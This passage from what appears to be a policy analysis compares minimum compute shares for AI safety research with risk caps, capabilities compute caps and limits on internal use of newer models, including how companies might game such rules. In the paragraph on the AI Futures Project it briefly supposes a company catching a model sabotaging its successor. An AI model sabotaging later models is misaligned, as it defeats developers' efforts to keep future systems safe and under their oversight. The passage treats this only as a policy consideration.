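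Definitions designed for a cap on capabilities compute can make this worse. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is reasonable when the aim is to limit the compute used for capabilities. Applied to a minimum share for safety research, the same approach would give a developer almost no credit for research that depends mainly on people.

Compute may become a better measure as AI agents do more of the research, because the agents run on chips, as experiments do. This seems to have begun in safety research, where agents accounted for a larger share of compute than in R&D as a whole, by Anthropic's July figures. A shortage of chips can also hold researchers back, as members of OpenAI's Superalignment team said happened to them. A minimum share would have given that team a claim to compute that managers could not easily refuse. Letting developers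 donate compute would help when a company has more chips than its own researchers can use and outsiders have too few.

The AI Futures Project itself thinks a well-run limit on risk would be better than fixed compute shares. Outside experts would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would require the company to stay below a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Fixed shares add most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but the group wants more of that time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI could help more with safety. A company that caught a model sabotaging its successor would also need to withdraw that model, which a 25% safety share would not require.

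But risk estimates are easier to manipulate than compute records. Companies would press the experts for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A minimum compute share applies equally to every company, and a violation is easier to prove. A limit on monthly risk might also lead companies to neglect research that produces results only years later, which a minimum compute share could support.

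Fist and colleagues worry about misuse of any new regulatory system. Their tests for AI policy include whether it avoids concentrating power in a few companies and avoids putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage. A minimum compute share would at least bind careless developers as well as cautious ones, but a rule requiring developers to publish their safety research could force the one with the best research to give the most away. Fist and colleagues also oppose legal mandates to disclose the science behind AI progress, and published safety research would probably contain some of it.

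Another option is to restrict which models a company may use for its own research, for example to those at least nine months old. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Hubinger, whose idea inspired the publication rule, has argued for blocking internal use of newer models instead of reallocating compute. The post rates caps on capabilities compute as about as good as this restriction or slightly better, and favours combining the two if politics allowed. Neither measure would set a quota for safety research, so a developer would have less reason to inflate its safety share. Under a cap, though, it could still gain by labelling capabilities work as safety research.

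The AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government first try a safety minimum of 5 to 20%, mainly to work out the publication rules. The number of exceptions researchers requested would show how much safety research depends on code their employers want to keep secret. A pilot without penalties would reveal less about gaming, because companies would have little to gain from cheating until the minimum became binding.
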